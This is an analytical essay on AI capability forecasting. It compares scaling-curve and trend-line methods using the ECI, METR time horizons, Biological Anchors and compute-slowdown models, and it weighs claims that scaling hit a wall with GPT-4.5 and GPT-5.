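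Epoch AI made this argument in 2025, when o3 was new. R1's RL had taken an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the largest training runs of any kind were above 10²⁶. With those figures, the formula gives about eleven months. Epoch AI expected RL to catch up within a year or so, and thought progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards. It was cautious about the starting point because developers had published little. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute for RL, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%, but both were also trained on reasoning written by other companies' models.

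Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that o3's RL had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies could increase this about 30-fold with the chips they had. If each generation uses ten times more compute, that is about one and a half generations. If o1's RL instead used about as much compute as R1's, o3's used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and RL compute could grow about 17-fold before reaching 10²⁶ FLOP. Both guesses leave room for a similar increase.

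Room in the budget doesn't guarantee progress. Redwood thought the main limit at the time was the supply of *environments*, tasks with automatic scoring, and that growth would be slower if people had to build them largely by hand. Redwood also asked whether RL mainly brings out abilities the base model already has, in which case the gains might soon end. Cheng and colleagues found evidence on both sides. Their trained models usually solved more maths problems than the base models with one try per problem, but often fewer with 1,024. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, RL raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

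The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared in the ECI record. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is also evidence against a slowdown. However, a commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sees the predicted pattern in METR's chart of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In the commenter's reading, gains were rapid while companies scaled up RL and returned to the older slope after o3. This is one person's interpretation of a chart with few points.

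The catch-up argument may still be right about slower growth in compute, since developers can make up for it with better base models, better RL methods or new kinds of tasks. Or a shortage of environments may have delayed the catch-up itself. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they rarely learn how a company divides its compute between pretraining and RL.

### What caused the acceleration of 2024?

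Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and noted that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. But April is five months before o1-preview. That model scored 135.8, about 6 points above the previous record, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set in June. (OpenAI's o1-mini, released the same day, scored slightly higher still.)

The early date could partly be a product of the fitting method. Two straight lines that are required to meet can show a bend in the trend but not a jump. Epoch AI's separately fitted lines rise by about 6.4 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14.2 for models with it. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, the lines meet $4.7/(14.2-6.4) \approx 0.6$ years earlier, in February 2024. A fit that allows only a bend would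 therefore tend to place it several months too early, even if nothing had changed before September.

For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI also tried fitting two lines that didn't have to meet. These gave the best forecasts across three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. The other three measures consist largely of maths and programming, where automatic checking makes RL easy to apply. WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in RL. We would expect this pattern if reasoning training caused the acceleration, but WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably. Epoch also notes that developers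 began using more RL, longer chains of thought and more compute per answer at around the same time, so we can't separate their effects with these data.

The harder evidence to explain comes from models without reasoning training, which also seem to have sped up in the spring of 2024:

| Period | Record-setting models | ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 126.2 to 127.6 | 1.3 |
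| April 2024 to February 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5, without reasoning training | 127.6 to 137.6 | 11.3 |
| September 2024 to June 2026 | o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, with reasoning training | 136.6 to 162.5 | 14.9 |

The first row may exaggerate the change. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1, and if the true score were at the bottom of that range, the first year's pace would have been about 6 points. GPT-4 was also far ahead of its competitors, so part of the later speed-up may just reflect how unusually long it took for a better model to appear.

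Analysts disagree about when the growth of METR's time horizons accelerated. Epoch AI puts the acceleration, of about 40%, in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, puts it in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without chain-of-thought training lie on the faster line. Because these estimates are more than half a year apart, the date can't be used to identify a cause.

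Reasoning training is still the best explanation for the jump in September 2024, and DeepSeek's results with V3 and R1 support it. How much reasoning training contributed to the wider acceleration is less certain. By the end of February 2025, the ECI record was 15 points above GPT-4 Turbo's score, and GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, was 10 points above it. Some of the later models without reasoning training may still have benefited from it indirectly. Epoch AI suspects in *The promise of reasoning models* that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 on the outputs of reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't have learned from o1-preview's public answers, though, because Anthropic released Sonnet nearly three months before o1-preview came out.

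## Forecasts that use one line as if it were the other

Getting a date from a scaling curve requires an assumption about how fast compute and methods will improve, while extending a frontier trend line assumes that they will keep improving as before. People often leave these assumptions out, and the resulting forecasts can be many years too early or too late.

### Opposite forecasts from one curve

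The same scaling laws can seem to support two opposite conclusions. The pessimistic argument goes like this:

1. With a fixed recipe, each further cut in loss multiplies the compute needed.
2. Returns to compute are therefore poor.
3. Therefore AI will improve slowly.

The optimistic argument starts from the same curve:

1. Loss has fallen smoothly while compute grew by many orders of magnitude.
2. The law will therefore probably hold for larger models.
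3. Therefore AI will keep improving.

In both arguments the first two steps are reasonable, but the third doesn't follow. The pessimist must also assume that compute will grow and methods will improve too slowly to make up for the poor returns. The optimist must also assume that developers will keep multiplying compute and, since the law is about loss, that lower loss will keep producing abilities people care about.

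The missing premise makes a big difference. In *The Scaling Paradox*, his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. The wait for another step of that size depends on the growth of the inputs:

| Growth in compute per year | Wait if methods stay the same | Wait if methods improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
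| 4 times | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 2 times | 6.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.3 times | 16 years | 3.1 years |

All six waits are consistent with the same scaling curve. The lower rows of the right-hand column may be too optimistic, because methods might improve more slowly if compute grew more slowly.

Ord's essay provides much of the pessimist's evidence. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and finds that, under the 2020 scaling law, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows that fast. He finds the same weakness in OpenAI's chart for o1, where accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each further gain of a few percentage points therefore multiplies the compute needed, a pattern he compares to a brute-force search.

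But Ord doesn't conclude that progress must be slow. He calls progress over time impressive even though progress per unit of resources is not, and describes the scaling laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He thinks early believers in scaling were impressed because there was so much room to spend more. A big company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the run could be worth the money if it led to AI that could do much of human work. He adds that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality, and that AI systems might eventually find better methods themselves.

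Ord does supply the premise about inputs, and his argument is sound but limited. His claim that better algorithms only reduce the resources needed by a constant factor is weaker, given the experiments in which Transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs. He also says that the Chinchilla results show even worse scaling than a power law. That is true of the total loss, but a floor alone would cause it, even if the reducible loss followed a power law exactly.

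### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020 made the premise about inputs explicit. Cotra estimated how much effective compute it would take to train *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking, and how fast effective compute was growing. If growth is steady, the wait is

$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{effective compute needed} \,/\, \text{effective compute now})}{g_C + g_M}$$

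where $g_C$ and $g_M$ are the growth rates of compute and methods, as before. Nobody knew how much compute AGI would need, so Cotra used several guesses based on biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s.

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thinks that most of its premises have held up well, including that AI would improve mainly through more compute, but that its date is about twenty years too late. He bases the comparison with real growth on John Crox's 2025 report card, which assessed Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model. Davidson had added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

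Crox took his observed figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had come close on the growth of spending and the falling price of compute, but they left out the trend towards longer training runs. Their largest error was in methods. Cotra expected methods to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch estimates 3.0 times. With compute growing 3.6 times a year, Epoch's figures imply that effective compute grows 10.7 times a year.

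Cotra's low figure came mainly from a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They found that a 2019 model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2012 model, to match its results. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a halving time twice as long, about 32 months, or a gain of 1.3 times a year. Her reason was that researchers can directly optimise a narrow task with a clear benchmark, whereas AGI might require progress on several problems at once. She warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on the others.

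Her caution was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction, since even the study's own rate would have been too low. Alexander thinks this is because researchers had already made the easy gains on image recognition, while language models still had plenty of room to improve.

An invented target shows how much this matters for the date. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020:

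| Growth in compute per year | Wait if methods improve 1.3-fold a year | Wait if methods improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 18 years | 12 years |
| 1.5 times | 41 years | 18 years |

Correcting the rate for methods brings the date forward by six years if compute grows quickly and by 23 years if it grows slowly. Nobody can multiply compute by 3.6 every year for decades, so a forecast that extends to the 2050s has to include slower years, when an error about methods has the largest effect.

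Some of the gain in Epoch's threefold rate may depend on growing compute. If so, $g_M$ would fall along with $g_C$, and the 18-year figure at the lower right would be too short. Biological Anchors still handled the two lines correctly. It had a term for each input, so Crox could trace most of the error to one number.

### A trend line when compute slows

Other forecasters extend the frontier trend. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the writer Richard Hanania quotes a critic who points to rapid growth in METR's time horizons, the ECI and another benchmark. "Extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines," the critic writes. The extrapolation holds only if whatever produced the past growth continues.

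Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to METR's line if growth in compute slowed. (Becker works at METR.) Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon $H$ depends only on effective compute, $MC$:

$$H = F(MC)$$

In the second, methods improve because developers run experiments:

$$\frac{1}{M}\frac{dM}{dt} \propto M^{-b}E^{\lambda}$$

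$E$ is the compute a developer uses for experiments, and $\lambda$ sets how much that compute helps. The term $M^{-b}$, with $b$ positive, means that improvements get harder to find as methods get better.

For methods to improve at a steady rate, $E^{\lambda}$ has to grow just fast enough to offset the shrinking $M^{-b}$. This requires $b\,g_M = \lambda\,g_E$, or $g_M = (\lambda/b)\,g_E$. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at rate $g$, the time horizon grows at

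$$g_H = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{b}\right)g$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same methods. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so $\varepsilon$ must have been roughly constant, which means that $F$ is a power law. If it stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, and halving one halves the other. In the terms of the derivation given earlier, the compute slowdown also slows methods in full proportion.

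To test whether $\varepsilon$ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the methods within each family are nearly the same while compute varies. They estimated Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They then fitted lines to 30 data points on log-log axes, with a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark but the same slope for all of them.

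After accounting for the different starting levels, the shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). Gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same corpus, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as the models grew. The team used the Chinchilla formula to estimate how much compute each model would have needed with an ideal split between parameters and data. When they repeated the fit with those estimates, R² rose to 0.949.

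The fitted value of $\varepsilon$ is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged methods makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Over the years, however, OpenAI's time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate as its total research compute, so tenfold growth in one has gone with roughly tenfold growth in the other. Anyone who read that historical relation as a scaling curve would expect a training run with twice the compute to double the horizon, but doubling it with the same methods would take about 4.6 times the compute.

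The fit is good, but it comes from only two model families, and Whitfill's team doesn't consider it decisive. It also tests only the first equation. Suppose growth in compute halves on the logarithmic scale, from 5 times a year to about 2.2. Under the full model, growth in time horizons would halve as well. If methods instead kept improving at the team's estimated rate of 3.5 times a year, growth in time horizons would fall by only about 28%. The experiment with Llama and Qwen can't distinguish these cases, because methods barely vary within a family.

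### A four-year delay, or seven

For the forecast, the team reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and data from Epoch AI. For the years to 2030, it used OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumed that compute per dollar would keep growing at its past rate, and that after 2030 total compute would grow at the same rate as in the last projected year. With these inputs, compute growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

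The slowdown delays 50% success on tasks that take a person one month by four years, from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the slow period. If the growth rate halves, the remaining wait doubles, so a milestone that was four years away arrives four years late. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it reaches the one-month mark later and is delayed more.

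The delays would be even longer if the levelling-off among the larger models is real. When the team fitted a curve whose slope could decline, R² rose to 0.972, and the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

OpenAI's spending plans have grown since then. The Information's headline put the computing bill at $350 billion, but CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two totals may not cover the same costs. If they do, and spending is 1.7 times higher in every year, growth rates after the initial increase stay the same. That increase would equal about five months of growth at the old pace and somewhat more after the slowdown, so most of the four-year delay would remain. If the extra money came mostly at the end of the decade, the slowdown would be milder.

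### Research labour

The most questionable assumption is that progress in methods depends on compute and not on the supply of researchers. Whitfill and colleagues say that this rules out a software intelligence explosion. Their conclusion hardly changed when they added human labour to the model. With OpenAI's research staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving the growth of compute still cut growth in time horizons by about 45%.

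That calculation treats labour as a number of people, but AI agents could make labour grow much faster. With the team's parameter values and compute growth slowing from 5 times a year to 2.2 times, research labour would have to grow about 8.4 times a year to prevent any slowdown in time horizons. Hiring couldn't plausibly grow that fast, but the work done by agents might for a while. At OpenAI, agents' work rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. But an agent's workday is worth less than a researcher's, and running agents takes compute that a developer could have used for experiments.

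Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that compute isn't the only thing that matters. METR found that the company's models began to improve about twice as fast without faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI assistance explained most of the acceleration. This should not have happened if growth in capability were strictly proportional to growth in compute. But training compute is only part of the compute that Whitfill's model uses, and Anthropic could have increased its spending on experiments. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 post about AI forecasts, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed.

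Forecasters who accept METR's estimate have moved their dates much earlier. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will be able to take over AI research. After METR's study, he moved his median from about 2030 to 2027, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz thinks AI will probably not reach this point in 2027, though he gives it a substantial chance. If Lifland is right, a slowdown in compute starting in 2028 would come too late to matter much. Whitfill's forecast of 2033 and Lifland's of 2027 refer to different milestones, but they also rest on different views of whether better methods can arrive without much more compute.

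### Forecasting by date or by inputs

Some forecasters argue that extending a straight-line trend over time predicts better than modeling inputs. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, but better tools and more investment speed it up. If these effects roughly cancel, a forecaster who models only some of them may do worse than one who just extends the trend. On this view, a collapse in investment would break the trend, but it is a mistake to adjust the forecast for every expected change in spending.

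In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used data on the cost and production of 62 other technologies to compare six proposed laws. They fitted each law to the earlier part of a record and checked how well it predicted the rest, a method called *hindcasting*. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time *cumulative production*, the total number of units ever made, doubles.

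Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good. The reason is that production tended to grow exponentially. Let $x$ be cumulative production, growing at a steady rate $g$ from $x_0$, and let $w$ be Wright's exponent. Then the cost is

$$c = a\,x^{-w} = a\,x_0^{-w}\,e^{-wgt}$$

so the cost also falls exponentially with time, as in Moore's law, at a rate of $wg$. This is the same substitution that turned a scaling curve into a trend over time.

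Suppose each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by 20%, and production has doubled every two years since records began. Moore's law and Wright's law fit this history equally well, and only a change in production growth makes it possible to distinguish them. If doublings continue every two years, both laws predict that the cost will fall to 33% of its present level in ten years. If doublings start to take five years, Moore's law still predicts 33%, but Wright's law predicts 64%.

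This is good evidence that forecasting by date works while inputs keep growing at their usual pace. It gives much less support to the claim that dates remain the better guide when inputs slow down, because the data contain few clear examples of slowdowns. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because Wright's law describes the cost of making something repeatedly, whereas METR's chart tracks what the best new model can do.

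Higher production can lower costs, but lower costs can also raise production, because cheaper products sell in greater numbers. Better AI models likewise bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute. A forecaster who treats OpenAI's spending plan as fixed could therefore be too pessimistic if models improve faster than expected, because the company might then spend more, and too optimistic if they disappoint.

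Extrapolating METR's chart by date or by inputs gives similar forecasts until about 2028, because Whitfill's projection has compute growing at close to its old rate until then. A surprise before then would count against both forecasts. Both used the seven-month doubling time, but METR's later estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024 are considerably shorter.

Cotra, who now works at METR, also had trouble forecasting from a trend over time. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress seemed faster, she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative,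 because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She didn't take that exact figure literally, given its wide margin of error. So far, Cotra has underestimated progress both when she modelled inputs and when she extended a trend, and neither mistake shows that the other method is better.

### Benchmarks and real work

Naam's main objection is to the vertical axis. He argues that METR's time horizons, and forecasts based on them, greatly overstate the length of the tasks that AI can handle in real research. He cites data published by OpenAI and Google on how often their agents succeed at tasks given by the companies' own staff.

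By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. He compares these figures with benchmark-based estimates of roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer. He calculates that the task lengths in the original AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project's leaders published in 2025, are more than 100 times too long.

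Those benchmark estimates are extrapolations. In METR's sample, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five extra ECI points, and forecasters use this rule to estimate newer models' horizons from their ECI scores. Naam reproduces a chart in which Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the best models. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody can yet check whether the rule holds beyond that point. Some of the gap may come from the rule rather than from a difference between benchmarks and real work.

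Another part of the gap comes from how human time is defined. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a tenfold difference in speed would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold, which is less than two doublings. But ten is the top of the range, and nobody has measured this factor for the research tasks in question.

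A fixed gap of a factor of 33 would only delay the forecasts, by about three years at a doubling time of seven months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because performance on real work is improving much more slowly than the benchmarks imply. We can check this roughly using OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). From March to October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

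If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups and put the success rates into METR's formula, we get:

| Success rate | Time horizon in March | Time horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam's claim looks right at 80% success but not at 50%. Epoch's trend of 14 ECI points a year and the five-point rule imply that the 80% horizon should have tripled in those seven months, but it grew by less than a third. At 50% success, performance on real work improved about as fast as METR's long-run trend, or faster.

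This calculation is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures depend on extending the formula to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Impossible tasks also affect the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 56% to reach 50%. Better models would still fail the impossible tasks, so the 80% horizon may stay short even while agents improve quickly.

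Success rates also depend on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The success rates understate the agents' progress if staff now delegate harder problems of the same estimated length, but overstate it if staff have learned to choose jobs that agents do well.

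An earlier finding by METR partly answers Naam. METR rated its tasks by messiness, and Todd describes how models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This suggests that progress on messy tasks is delayed, not permanently slower. However, none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research, so the finding may not extend to the work that OpenAI and Google describe. METR is also still revising its methods. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

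Given Naam's data, a model with a one-month time horizon on METR's tasks might still fail often on much shorter assignments inside a company. The data don't show whether Whitfill's 2033 is the right date for METR's measure. A company could measure progress on real work more reliably by saving a sample of past assignments, having staff record how long each one took, and giving the same sample to every new model.

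## Claims that scaling has hit a wall

Naam accepts that AI systems are improving and argues about how much that improvement is worth in real work. Other critics go further and argue that scaling has hit a wall. The word "wall" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The curve breaks: loss departs from the scaling curve | Larger and larger runs of one recipe miss their forecasts by growing amounts, even after retuning |
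| Lower loss stops paying: loss follows the curve, but useful ability hardly improves | Models from one recipe reach the predicted loss, get the same further training, and barely improve on tests that still have room for improvement |
| The inputs stop growing: compute, data or money runs short | Records of chips, spending and the supply of text |
| The frontier flattens: the best available model stops improving | No new record for much longer than usual, on a test that could register one |

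Only someone who knows a company's recipe and its forecasts can show that a scaling curve has broken. Open projects such as Marin publish both, but the leading companies don't, so a disappointing product launch doesn't prove that a curve has broken. Even a proven break would apply to only one recipe, and the frontier could keep rising if developers switched to another.

To judge whether lower loss still improves ability, we need to know how large a gain to expect. The earlier comparison of two Llama 3.1 models implies a gain of about 4.6 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute. A gain of 4 points from ten times the compute would be close to that rate, though it would look small next to the frontier's 14 points a year. A gain near zero would be a bad sign, but if the model's loss had also missed its forecast, the problem could be the scaling curve used to predict loss rather than the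 link between loss and ability.

A shortage of chips, text or money stops a developer from moving further along a curve, but it doesn't change what more compute would do. It also doesn't immediately flatten the frontier, because methods can still improve. In the earlier worked example, methods that became three times as efficient each year would cut the reducible loss by 16% a year even if compute didn't grow, though methods might improve more slowly without that growth.

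The frontier can pause for reasons unrelated to scaling. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. GPT-4's lead lasted so long mostly because it had been so far ahead, and faster progress followed. Another gap much longer than three months would be unusual, but it wouldn't prove that progress had ended.

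Frontier results can keep improving even if the fixed-recipe scaling curve no longer holds, because companies can get better results by spending more on each answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord says this is ending the era in which everyone could buy the same AI, citing an OpenAI subscription that costs ten times as much as the ordinary one.

### Orion and its rivals

In November 2024, the press made versions of all four claims within about a week. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The article said some OpenAI researchers thought Orion was better at language tasks but not reliably better at coding. These are claims about ability, but the headline was about a slowing rate of improvement, and the article cited a shortage of good new text as one cause.

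Bloomberg followed with similar reports about Google's next Gemini model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. It reported that Opus did better than its predecessor on Anthropic's tests, but by less than the company expected given the model's size and cost. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Taken literally, that could mean pretraining no longer followed the scaling curve. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on social media that there was no wall.

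None of these reports gave a loss, a forecast or a compute figure, so they couldn't show that results had departed from a scaling curve. They had better evidence about ability, because people who had used the models were disappointed. But those people were comparing Orion's improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3, and by Ord's estimate GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. If Orion used ten times as much as GPT-4, the increase in compute was only a little over half as large on a logarithmic scale, so the same curve would predict a smaller improvement.

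The frontier was still advancing when the Orion reports appeared, as o1-preview had beaten the previous ECI record by about 6 points two months earlier. The reports described trouble with one kind of training, which didn't mean that AI progress was ending.

Orion came out, but Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and outsiders still don't know whether the reason was its abilities, its running costs or something else.

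### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, without reasoning training. It charged developers 30 times as much per word of input as it did for GPT-4o. Many users found the improvement hard to notice, and critics took the model as proof that more pretraining had stopped helping.

OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute. Its staff have said they treat a whole version number as about a hundredfold increase in compute, which would make half a number about tenfold. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among the people who built the model, records part of that remark. It also records that they regarded the company's internal code as their best test of a model, because they knew it wasn't on the internet, and that they joked that a model is its "monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the single repository that holds the company's code.

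GPT-4.5 looks very good compared with GPT-4 but disappointing compared with DeepSeek-V3. It scores 137.6 on the ECI, 11.4 points above GPT-4, while at the Llama slope ten times the compute would add only 4.6 points. DeepSeek-V3, which came out two months earlier, scores 133.1. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, and Epoch AI uses a rough figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining. That is about 36 times as much, and at the Llama slope 36 times the compute should add about 7 points, but GPT-4.5 is only 4.5 points ahead.

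Neither comparison isolates the effect of scale. GPT-4.5 benefited from almost two more years of research than GPT-4 and had different further training, while DeepSeek used a different recipe altogether. Dollars are also only a rough guide to FLOP. To find out whether lower loss still improved performance, OpenAI would have had to train a smaller model with GPT-4.5's recipe, give both models the same further training and compare them. If it did this, it hasn't published the results.

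The case against GPT-4.5 was stronger on price. In April 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw the model from its API within three months because the new GPT-4.1 did about as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost. OpenAI was judging which model was worth running, and a company could reach the same judgement even if all its models' results lay exactly on the scaling curve.

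### GPT-5

The release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 revived the debate over whether scaling had hit a wall. People had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4 and expected a large improvement. Gary Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and several commentators asked whether AI was about to stop improving.

Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, whose name suggested a hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. In its hypothetical example, which uses round numbers, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the reasoning methods that researchers developed around September 2024, the same $2 million of further training could give equal performance with only $20 million of pretraining. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million.

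At those prices, a company can improve on its largest model by doing more reasoning training on a much smaller one. Epoch AI added that OpenAI's total development costs may not have fallen, because the experiments needed to develop the new methods also use compute. It expected the saving to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and didn't use a larger pretraining run. GPT-5 would then be almost no evidence about whether a larger run would have worked, and comparisons with GPT-4.5 that assume a large increase in compute would be mistaken.

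The frontier didn't flatten either. GPT-5 scored 150.0, 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5, and three models had beaten its record by mid-December. GPT-5 was disappointing mainly compared with what people expected from its name, partly because OpenAI had released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so much of the progress had already reached the public.

### OpenAI's loss on its own code

Outsiders had no loss figures for these models until November 2026, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post by Jakub Pachocki with the chart of loss against date. The text of the post gives a few approximate values, and Zvi Mowshowitz describes the models in between:

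| Base model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | ECI of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than GPT-4, similar to GPT-5.5 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | roughly 0.82 | |
| A later model in 2026 | about 0.76 | |

The value for GPT-5.6 Sol is an indirect estimate. Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said this was roughly similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. GPT-4.5 therefore probably falls between 0.91 and 0.82.

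In the chart, the loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5 (Orion), whose loss was clearly lower. More pretraining did lower the loss, even though GPT-4.5 had been cited as proof that scaling had hit a wall. We can't tell whether the loss fell as much as OpenAI's scaling curve predicted, because OpenAI published its forecast for GPT-4 but not for GPT-4.5.

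The flat stretch is therefore poor evidence of a broken curve. Hobbyists who tested how much OpenAI's models know about events in each month suspect that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all came from one pretraining run, which OpenAI topped up with newer text. If so, several points on the chart are nearly repeated measurements of one base model, and we would expect them to agree. In November 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis similarly claimed that OpenAI hadn't completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o. Such a gap could result from failed runs, a shortage of suitable chips or a decision to put the money into reasoning training, and the loss chart doesn't show which.

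Loss can also stay flat while the compute needed to reach it falls. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out 33 months apart. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a company could reach GPT-4's loss at the end of that period with about a twentieth of the compute. OpenAI may have used much of its progress to make base models cheaper instead of better.

### Flat loss, rising ability

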